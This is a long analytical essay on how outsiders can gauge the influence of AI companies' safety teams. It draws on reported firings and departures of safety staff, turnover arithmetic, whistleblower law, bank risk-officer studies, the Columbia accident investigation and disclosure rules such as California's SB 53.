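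The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported an allegation that the three safety researchers OpenAI fired had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI itself said, more vaguely, that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they protested, it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed the three broke its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.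 An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers wrote that they had stayed within their roles and followed the company's norms at the time. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while Korbak was dealing with METR. Balesni was negotiating with people at other companies about keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to end her access, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told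 the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

They also described on social media the reasons OpenAI had given them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said she was told that she had accessed the executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

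The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI refers to "clear policies", while Korbak and colleagues describe policies that the company was still working out. Dated copies of the policies and of the messages to METR would probably settle this, but neither side has published them. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about former employees, but it could publish its rules on contact with outside evaluators without discussing individuals. The letter asks it to set out such rules so that staff don't have to guess.

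Two facts count against the idea that OpenAI punishes dissent in general. The researchers feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it announced that METR would assess its models from inside the company. Also, according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing. If the company dismissed everyone who called for a slowdown, far more than three people would have lost their jobs. It may still have dismissed three well-known people to deter others. We don't know why OpenAI dismissed them, and their former colleagues may not know either. That uncertainty is enough to make some of those colleagues more cautious.

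### Objections that come before a dismissal

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about the company's security. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*.

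The number of these cases is weak evidence that companies dismiss safety staff for objecting. Safety staff object to things as part of their job, so almost anyone dismissed from a safety team will have objected to something recently. Suppose a company dismisses 1 per cent of its employees for misconduct every year, regardless of their opinions. A safety department of 200 would lose about two people a year this way, and a newspaper could truthfully describe both as employees who had raised concerns.

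Comparing people who broke the same rule is a better test of whether a company dismissed employees for criticising it. Suppose 20 employees shared similar information without permission, and four of them had publicly criticised a launch. The company dismisses three of the 20, all of them critics. If it had picked three at random, the chance that all three would be critics is 1 in 285, so the company would need to explain what else they had in common. Outsiders rarely have the records to make this comparison, but a court or a board committee could ask for them.

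### Three teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it computing power. When Jan Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its wider research, according to Fortune (2024).

The AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the world were for very capable AI, closed that October when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Quartz reports that the team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist and that other members would join other teams. In a reply reported by Newsio (2024), OpenAI praised Brundage and said it was confident he would raise the quality of policymaking from his new role.

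According to Beecom, some of the AGI Readiness team's projects were to move to the Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created that team in September 2024, disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" but had left by August. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, OpenAI described the disbanding as routine but did not say where the team's other members had gone.

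A team's members can therefore be "absorbed into other teams" without their work moving with them. OpenAI kept all seven members of Mission Alignment, but outsiders can trace the projects from AGI Readiness through only one reorganisation.

How much a closure matters also depends on what the team did. TechCrunch's story about Mission Alignment exists in two versions. In the version Ropek (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, the team worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". In the version Ftrain quotes, its job was to communicate the company's mission to the public and staff. Closing a team that tests models could lead to the release of a dangerous one, which is unlikely to result from closing a team that explains the mission. Mission Alignment had seven people and a broad purpose, so it was probably not OpenAI's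 main protection against any particular risk.

### Why people resign

A resignation may follow a lost argument, a better offer or the end of a project, and people often have several reasons at once. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. His public letter said that he had achieved what he wanted there and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values. Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. His complaint was about the limits on what an employee can say, and it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored his advice.

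Some resignations are partly about another company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. NPR reported that the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's agents, contributed to the decision. Coxon's warning may be correct, but it is weak evidence about how much influence Anthropic's safety staff have on the company.

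David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more relevant to influence, because he led the writing of the company's safety reports and so was well placed to see how it used them. Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that Robinson had quit and had called OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Such a general judgement is hard to check, however senior the person who makes it. It would be much more useful if Robinson named a report that OpenAI had changed or a warning that it had overridden.

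One resignation seldom reveals much about a team, but many resignations in a short time might.

### A loss of 14 from 30

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

The reported loss of 14 people from an original 30 is an estimate by one former employee, Kokotajlo, who had left that April and must have learned about later departures from outside the company. But Goldman names ten others who had left, which makes eleven with Kokotajlo. If all eleven were among the original 30, most of the 14 departures can be checked by name. OpenAI first gave no comment, then said in a statement that it was proud of its safety record and valued debate, without addressing the number.

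If 15 per cent of staff normally leave each year, a group of 30 should lose four or five people a year (30 × 0.15 = 4.5). The table shows how likely a loss of 14 or more would be in a full year if each person decided independently whether to leave. The real departures happened over about eight months, which makes them a little more surprising than the same loss over a full year.

| Normal yearly turnover | Expected loss from 30 | Chance of losing 14 or more |
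|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5 | about 1 in 26,000 |
| 20% | 6 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 30% | 9 | about 1 in 25 |

Ordinary turnover can't plausibly explain the loss if the usual rate is 15 or 20 per cent, but it might at 30 per cent, particularly because journalists notice the group with the worst year. Among 50 groups of this size with 30 per cent turnover, we would expect two to lose 14 or more people by chance. An outsider therefore needs to know the turnover rate for similar staff at the same company, which OpenAI has not published.

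People also influence each other's decisions to leave. Colleagues may follow a respected leader, and a rival may hire several friends together. Kokotajlo thought the departures from OpenAI were uncoordinated and described people as "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He admitted that he couldn't speak for all of them, and John Schulman, a co-founder, wrote when he moved to Anthropic that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

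The departures are still good evidence that something unusual was driving safety researchers out. Leike and several anonymous colleagues had complained about a shortage of computing power, so lost arguments were probably part of the reason. We can't tell from the number of departures alone how large a part they played. That number also doesn't cover all the safety staff OpenAI lost, because other people there worked on the safety of current models. Some of the 16 who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

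The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who had left after leading safety or ethics work: Achiam, Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar. But Fortune (2026) names at least six executives in other jobs who left or stepped down between April and August, including the heads of enterprise sales and of the Sora video app. Whether safety leaders left at a higher rate depends on how many leaders each group had. On these counts, if OpenAI had 10 safety leaders and 15 others, both groups lost 40 per cent, but if it had 10 and 60, safety leaders left at four times the rate of the others.

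### Indicators that a company could report

Most of these ambiguities come from missing figures that a company has or could easily collect.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relative turnover | The team's yearly departure rate ÷ the rate for staff with similar jobs and seniority elsewhere in the company | Small teams vary a lot by chance |
| Team lifespan | Months from a team's creation to its closure, compared with product teams | A team may close because it has finished |
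| Fate of duties | Share of a closed team's duties that a named person still has time to do six months later | The new person may report to a product manager |
| Non-disparagement terms | Share of departing staff who promised not to criticise the company | Some people keep quiet without signing anything |
| Use of reporting channels | Reports made, reports that led to a change, and complaints of retaliation | Few reports may mean few problems or little trust |

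The company should report resignations, dismissals and transfers separately, because they have different causes. If a team of 30 loses four people to resignation, one to dismissal and nine to other departments, its turnover is 47 per cent with transfers included and 17 per cent without them.

A team with little influence may still have low turnover. Its members may stay, whatever they think of the company, because they would forfeit shares worth several years' pay by leaving, or its critics may have already left.

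It is easy to calculate how long a team lasted from public announcements. Superalignment lasted about 10 months of a planned four years and hadn't finished its task, and Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. But what happens to a team's duties after it closes matters more than how long it lasted. Suppose a team had ten duties. Six months after it closes, a named person with enough time is doing six of them, three are assigned to an engineer who is too busy to do them, and nobody has the last. The company can say that it reassigned nine duties, but only six are getting done.

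### Agreements not to criticise, and the law

What outsiders learn from departures depends on what former employees are free to say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade staff to mention that it existed. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

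Agreements that bar departing staff from criticizing a company badly distort the evidence. Suppose ten people leave one company over safety and eight of them sign, while four leave another for the same reason and none sign. The public hears two complaints about the first company and four about the second, so the second looks worse even though fewer people left it. It is therefore worth asking for both companies' terms before comparing how many critics they have.

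The law gives some protection to staff who report safety problems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

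These protections have large gaps. The Californian Act covers employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants would have to rely on other laws. The Act also doesn't list journalists, or outside evaluators such as METR, among the people to whom staff can safely report. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes a 2024 open letter in which thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, warned that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient. They argued that it mainly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

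A protected channel is useful only if people trust it, and an anonymous survey can help show whether they do. Suppose a company's 200 safety staff make three reports in a year. If five of them say in the survey that they had a serious concern, the channel is receiving most of the concerns it should. If 40 say so, at least 37 kept their concern to themselves or raised it somewhere else, and the company should find out which.

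## Have measures of influence predicted results in other industries?

Hardly any research has tested whether AI companies with more powerful safety teams go on to do less harm. The question is easier to study in banking, because a bank's losses show up in its accounts and share price. Much like a safety team, a bank's chief risk officer is supposed to stop colleagues from taking dangerous risks for short-term gain.

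### An index of risk officers' power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether US banks with stronger risk management took fewer dangerous risks. They also considered that risk managers might be a symbolic team, making no difference because banks appoint them "without giving them any real powers, merely to satisfy bank supervisors".

Their Risk Management Index combines six facts, which they collected by hand, mostly from public filings.

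| Component | Definition | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The bank has an officer responsible for risk across the whole company | 80.6% |
| Rank | This officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| High pay | The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay, without shares and options, ÷ the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| Board experience | An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
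| Board activity | The risk committee met more often than the average bank's | 43.9% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six facts using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. Facts that tend to occur together get large weights. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide which facts matter most, but the weights don't show which ones best prevent losses.

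Listed US companies only have to disclose what their five highest-paid executives earn, so the pay figures are incomplete. If a risk officer was not among the five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer's pay, as a percentage of the chief executive's, was one percentage point below the fifth executive's. For example, if the fifth executive earns 30 per cent as much as the chief executive, the risk officer is counted as earning 29 per cent, even if the true figure is 10. This makes weak risk officers look stronger than they are, which should make it harder to find a link between the index and risk.

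Only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer or equivalent in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. By then, outsiders could no longer distinguish the banks by whether they had one, but they could still compare how well the officers were paid. In 2009, fewer than half of the banks had a risk officer among their five highest-paid executives.

### Results in the 2007–08 crisis

The sample was the 72 listed companies among the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which own banks and often other financial businesses. The 72 companies held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets. The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. This fall averaged 4.7 per cent over the whole period studied.

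Ellul and Yerramilli averaged each bank's index for 2005 and 2006, before the crisis, and compared it with the bank's results in 2007 and 2008. Banks with a higher index had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Tail risk was about 10.6 per cent lower at banks whose index was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between a middling bank and one that outranks five in six. If the middling bank's shares fell by 8 per cent on its worst days, the other bank's would have fallen by about 7.1 per cent. That reduction is useful, but a bank with a powerful risk officer still did badly in the crisis.

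Ellul and Yerramilli found no statistically significant link between a bank's index and its holdings of the risky mortgage securities central to the crisis, once they accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many. Before that adjustment, banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer. So the study shows that banks with stronger risk management did better, but it does not clearly show which dangerous decisions their risk managers prevented.

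From 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index was also associated with a fall in tail risk the following year of between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent, depending on the method. When Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment banks to the main tests, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, they still found lower tail risk at banks with a higher index.

The researchers tried to examine the risk officer's pay separately from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's relative pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee. But over the longer period, neither component was significantly associated with tail risk when each bank was compared only with itself. Using one component, such as pay, in place of the whole index would be unwise.

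### Powerful risk officers or cautious banks?

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer gets credit for the bank's caution. A bank that plans to take big risks may instead hire a strong risk officer to manage them, which would hide some of the good the officer does.

Ellul and Yerramilli used each year's index to predict the next year's risk, so that the risk could not have caused the index directly. They compared each bank with itself in other years, which removed the effect of any lasting difference in culture between banks. They also allowed for a bank's tail risk in the two previous years, in case a bad experience had changed both its risk management and its later behaviour.

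A bank might still become more cautious, and so promote its risk officer and cut its risks at the same time. Banks in general strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in US banking law. The study therefore predicted each bank's index after 2000 from how much *other* banks of similar size had raised theirs in those years, since one bank becoming more cautious can't explain what its peers did. The predicted index was still linked to lower tail risk.

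This test assumes that what a bank's peers did around 1999 affected the bank's later risk only through its own risk management. This is debatable because banks of similar size often do similar business. Ellul and Yerramilli think powerful risk officers and changing attitudes to risk both matter, and that their effects are very hard to tell apart. They claim that changing attitudes can't explain the whole link, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

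### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a tougher test possible by requiring listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed at banks that already had them and at banks that had to create them.

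The comparison matters because bank risk fell after the Act anyway. Suppose a typical daily movement in share price fell from 3 to 2 per cent at banks that had to appoint a risk officer, and from 2.8 to 1.8 per cent at banks that already had one. If we looked only at the first group, we would credit the new officers with the fall of one percentage point. But the second group had the same fall without a new appointment, so the estimated effect is zero.

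*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a later version of the study, with data up to 2018. The researchers ran 120 versions of the test. Risk was significantly lower in 3 per cent of them, significantly higher in 14 per cent, and not significantly different in the rest. If they used the common 5 per cent threshold for significance, chance alone would produce a significant reduction in about 2.5 per cent of tests.

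Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that this does not refute Ellul and Yerramilli. They studied whether a bank had a risk officer or committee, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index mostly measures how much standing these have. A bank can obey the law by giving somebody the title but little power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also defined a risk officer more strictly, leaving out chief credit officers and others whom Ellul and Yerramilli had counted.

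Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found a similar contrast. Banks that the Act forced to set up a committee did not become less risky. Banks that had chosen to have one showed lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. They also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees and concluded that the committees do more than rubber-stamp managers' proposals, though the chairs had an obvious reason to give that impression. The chairs' complaint that regulatory tasks used up much of the committee's time is more informative, and suggests one way a compulsory committee could be busy without making its bank safer.

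Whom a risk officer reports to may matter more than whether the company has a risk committee. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 372 US banks. Those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits in the crisis, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse than other banks. Having a separate risk committee made no clear difference. Only 49 of the banks had a risk officer on the executive board, so the findings about risk officers probably rest on a small part of the sample. Still, they are some of the best evidence that it matters whom the head of a safety team reports to.

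A risk officer can also have influence in the wrong direction. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. The researchers suggest that the risk officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk and saw derivatives as a way to get it. In a summary by the American Sociological Association, Pernell adds that risk officers tried to shrink banks' financial margin for error, and that other managers may have become less careful once somebody else was in charge of risk. The product managers who assumed that a colleague had already checked for harm made the same mistake.

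Both studies could be right, since a bank with a powerful risk officer might hold more derivatives and still lose less than its rivals in a crisis. But the derivatives study is a reason not to treat high rank and pay as good signs in themselves. If an AI company promotes its head of safety and judges her by how quickly models pass review, she may use her influence to get them approved.

### Dividing 100 points of influence

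The bank index infers power from rank and pay, whereas marketing researchers have asked managers about influence directly. *Marketing's Influence within the Firm* (Homburg, Workman and Krohmer, 1999) surveyed managers in the United States and Germany, who divided 100 points among departments according to how much influence each had over a particular decision, such as pricing. It found that marketing departments had substantial influence.

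An AI company could use the same method for the decision to launch a model this month. In this invented example, three managers divide the points.

| Department | Safety manager | Product manager | Finance manager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Product | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Research | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Legal | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Sales | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

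The safety team averages 20 points, half as many as the product team. The product manager gives the safety team three times as many points as the team's own manager does. Perhaps he drops risky features because he expects the team to object, and its manager never hears about them. Or he may be exaggerating the influence of a process that he finds easy to get through. Asking both managers for a recent example of the team's influence would help to tell which explanation is right.

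The method forces people to compare departments, whereas a manager who is asked only whether each department is influential can politely say yes to all of them. But the points are shares of a fixed total, so the safety team's score can rise because the lawyers have lost influence, even if the team affects no more decisions than before. It is also important to ask about different decisions separately, because a team with 60 points for the wording of warnings and 4 for launch dates averages 32, which hides the difference.

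The points measure opinions about influence, not influence in Dahl's sense. A team that always recommends what the chief executive already wants could score well. Collecting answers from several departments reduces individual bias, but it can't correct a mistake that everybody shares.

In *Marketing Department's Influence Within the Firm*, Verhoef and Leeflang (2009) examined what gives a marketing department influence and whether that influence helps the company. According to *Getting Marketing Back in the Boardroom*, an account of the research, they interviewed 25 executives at leading Dutch firms and surveyed several hundred managers. The main sources of influence were innovativeness and accountability (the department's ability to show what its work achieved). Departments had less influence at companies that focused on the short term.

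The marketing department's influence was linked indirectly to company performance. Companies with influential marketing departments were more attentive to their customers and competitors, and more attentive companies reported better results. These are associations in a survey, and the cause may run the other way, since a successful company may have more money and patience for its marketing staff.

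The finding about accountability implies that a safety team may have little influence because its results are hard to demonstrate, even if they are good. A marketing department can point to sales, but a safety team's best work is preventing harm. James, the intern who could not prove that his company would lose money by leaving its platform alone, had this problem.

*Marketing Department Power and Firm Performance* (Feng, Morgan and Rego, 2015) measured the power of marketing departments at 612 listed US companies between 1993 and 2008. It used public data on senior executives, such as marketing executives' titles and their share of top managers' pay, rather than people's opinions. Companies with more powerful marketing departments later had higher profits and shareholder returns. The measure resembles the bank index and has the same weakness, because a company that expects to grow may promote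 its marketing executives first. By this measure, marketing's power had generally grown, although many people at the time believed it was declining, which shows how much results depend on the method.

### Data protection officers

Privacy is closer to AI safety than marketing is. The European Data Protection Board's survey on data protection officers found that some lacked support or independence, but most respondents said that officers had enough resources and received no instructions on how to do their job, and that organisations usually followed the officers' advice.

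The survey is useful because it covers resources, independence and reporting lines together, and an AI company could put the same questions to its safety staff. It does not show whether organisations with well-supported officers protect personal data better. National authorities could investigate this, since organisations must report serious data breaches to them. But a good officer might notice and report breaches that a weak one would miss, which would give the better-protected organisation the worse record.

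### NASA before the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing to check for damage, but managers did not obtain them.

NASA had a large safety organisation, and its staff attended the meetings that discussed the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the safety staff had gone along with the analysis instead of questioning it. Engineers who were worried had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe.

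The investigators traced part of this failure to how NASA organised its safety staff. The safety office at headquarters set policy but had no direct authority over the staff who worked on shuttle safety. Those staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, so the managers whose decisions they were supposed to challenge also controlled their budget. The safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at the same time.

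After the Challenger accident of 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office, and NASA created one at headquarters. In 2003, the Columbia accident investigators concluded that it still lacked the independence the commission had intended. They recommended giving the office its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle program's safety staff. They also recommended creating an independent body to control technical requirements and any exemptions from them.

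An outsider could have found the problem at NASA by asking who paid the safety staff, but not by counting them or the meetings they attended. But a single accident can't show how much this funding arrangement contributed. Other organisations may fund their safety staff in the same way and avoid disaster, and independent staff might also have misjudged the foam, which had struck shuttles before without catastrophe. The case is good evidence of how a safety office can fail, but the bank studies are better evidence of how much independence usually helps.

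### Would the same methods work for AI companies?

The measure of results is the hardest part to copy for AI companies. A bank that takes foolish risks loses its own money, and its share price falls. But if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the users suffer, and the company's share price may not move.

Counting reports of harm is not an easy substitute, because a good safety team makes harm easier to report. Suppose company A's product harms 1,000 people and 5 per cent of them report it, while company B's harms 400 and 25 per cent report it. Company B receives 100 reports and company A receives 50, so B looks twice as dangerous even though it harmed fewer people. For the most severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, there may be nothing to count for years, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli had about a dozen bad days per bank to study every year.

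There is also less data on executives at AI companies. A company with no listed shares usually doesn't have to publish what its executives earn. At a company as large as Google or Microsoft, the head of AI safety is unlikely to be among the five highest-paid people, so their pay would remain unknown. The bank index also leaves shares out of the risk officer's pay. Shares make up much of senior pay at AI companies, and a founder who runs safety may own a very valuable stake, so a similar index could badly understate a safety head's standing.

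There are also very few frontier AI companies. Suppose a researcher ranks four of them by the power of their safety teams and again by how much harm their products do. If the two were unrelated, the rankings would still match perfectly about 4 per cent of the time, and they would differ by at most one swap of neighbouring companies about 17 per cent of the time. Only a perfect match would be at all persuasive, and even that could arise because more cautious companies have both stronger teams and safer products.

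Large online platforms are a more promising group to study, because there are more of them and the Digital Services Act makes them publish regular reports and audits. All of them must have a head of compliance, so a researcher would learn nothing from checking that the post exists, as with bank risk officers by 2008. The researcher would have to compare the rank, money and access to directors that each head of compliance has, and then see which platforms deal better with the risks they identify.

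## How can an outsider judge a company from what it discloses?

An outsider can begin to judge how much influence a company's ethics or safety team has by asking the company questions. Biddle and colleagues wrote a list of questions for journalists, auditors, regulators and other investigators to ask, and a rule for interpreting the answers.

### Questions for a company

The questions fall into three groups.

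| Group | Examples | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Is the office genuine? | Does it set specific requirements for product teams? Which of the company's values justify them? | Its charter, and the requirements it has issued |
| Does it have power? | Can it refuse a project, and has it ever done so? What would go wrong for the company without it? | Approvals and refusals, and evidence that teams followed its guidance |
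| Can it monitor others, and can others monitor it? | What is its budget? Who assesses its work? Can former employees criticise the company freely? | Budgets, staff records, and procedures for gathering information |

Asking whether the ethics or safety team has ever refused a project is especially useful, because a company can't answer by quoting its principles. An investigator can also ask for the date of the refusal and the name of the product.

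Biddle and colleagues suggest testing companies as well as questioning them. For instance, a researcher could report a fault in a chatbot, ask the company to do what its published policy promises, and record how long the company takes. This shows how the company responds to one outsider, and it may treat its own staff better or worse.

### When a company doesn't answer

According to Biddle and colleagues, a company that advertises its commitment to ethics is obliged to answer critical questions about it. If the company provides evidence that its ethics office is genuine and has power, outsiders have good reason to believe it. If it can't or won't answer satisfactorily, they have good reason to suspect that the office is symbolic. Biddle and colleagues call this reasoning defeasible, meaning further evidence can overturn it.

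How much suspicion a refusal to answer justifies depends on how often companies with influential teams also refuse. Suppose 100 companies have symbolic teams, 100 have influential ones, and 80 of the first group refuse. The fewer companies in the second group that refuse, the more reason an outsider has to suspect that a company that refuses has a symbolic team.

| Refusals by companies with influential teams | All refusals | Share that come from companies with symbolic teams |
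|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 89% |
| 40 | 120 | 67% |
| 70 | 150 | 53% |

In the last row, a refusal reveals almost nothing, because half of all the companies have symbolic teams anyway.

Companies can have innocent reasons for refusing to disclose information. A detailed account of how a model helped testers with a biological weapon could help an attacker. Figures on a very small team could reveal what its members earn, and a record of rejected warnings could help somebody sue the company.

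These reasons justify withholding some facts but not others. An attacker gains nothing from learning who can refuse a launch, so a company that won't disclose that deserves more suspicion than one that withholds its test results. It is harder to judge a company that won't say how often the team was overruled, because even a total might prompt a plaintiff to demand the underlying records. An investigator could ask the company to show those records to an independent auditor instead. If the company also refuses that, concern about publicity is no longer a good explanation.

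A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows why a single unanswered question proves little. The institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, sent 35 questions to nine AI companies in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey.

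One question was how many technical staff worked on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their size. Z.ai would have ranked first on this question alone. Yet the index's reviewers gave it an F for governance and accountability, and gave Anthropic a B, the highest grade. Z.ai had skipped the whistleblowing questions.

The rule also applies only to companies that advertise their ethics. Biddle and colleagues leave open what to infer when a company makes no such claims and answers no questions. That is reasonable if the accusation is ethics washing, since the company never claimed to be ethical. But someone deciding whether to trust the company's chatbot has no more reason for confidence than if the company had made such claims and then refused to answer questions.

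### What companies must disclose

Polished answers are easy to write, so they are more convincing if the company could be punished for lying. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), creates that threat for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must describe how they review safety assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that they follow the framework.

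These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. This is a good way to handle omissions that may be innocent, because the company has to give a reason that somebody can check later.

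A company could comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act by writing that its executives consider the safety team's advice, without revealing how often they take it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the Act with ten principles, such as accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

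New York has amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California's law closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the amended act takes effect. The text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". A large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties make promises more credible, but they also give lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises that are hard to break, such as one to consult the safety team "where appropriate".

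In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Those that sign agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the company, and to give these people suitable staff, money, computing power and information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code also expects companies to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions. These commitments cover more of what gives a team influence than the American laws do. However, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025), the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what a company tells the EU's AI Office about them.

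### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute collects much of what companies publish. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The four indicators on governance and accountability cover a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

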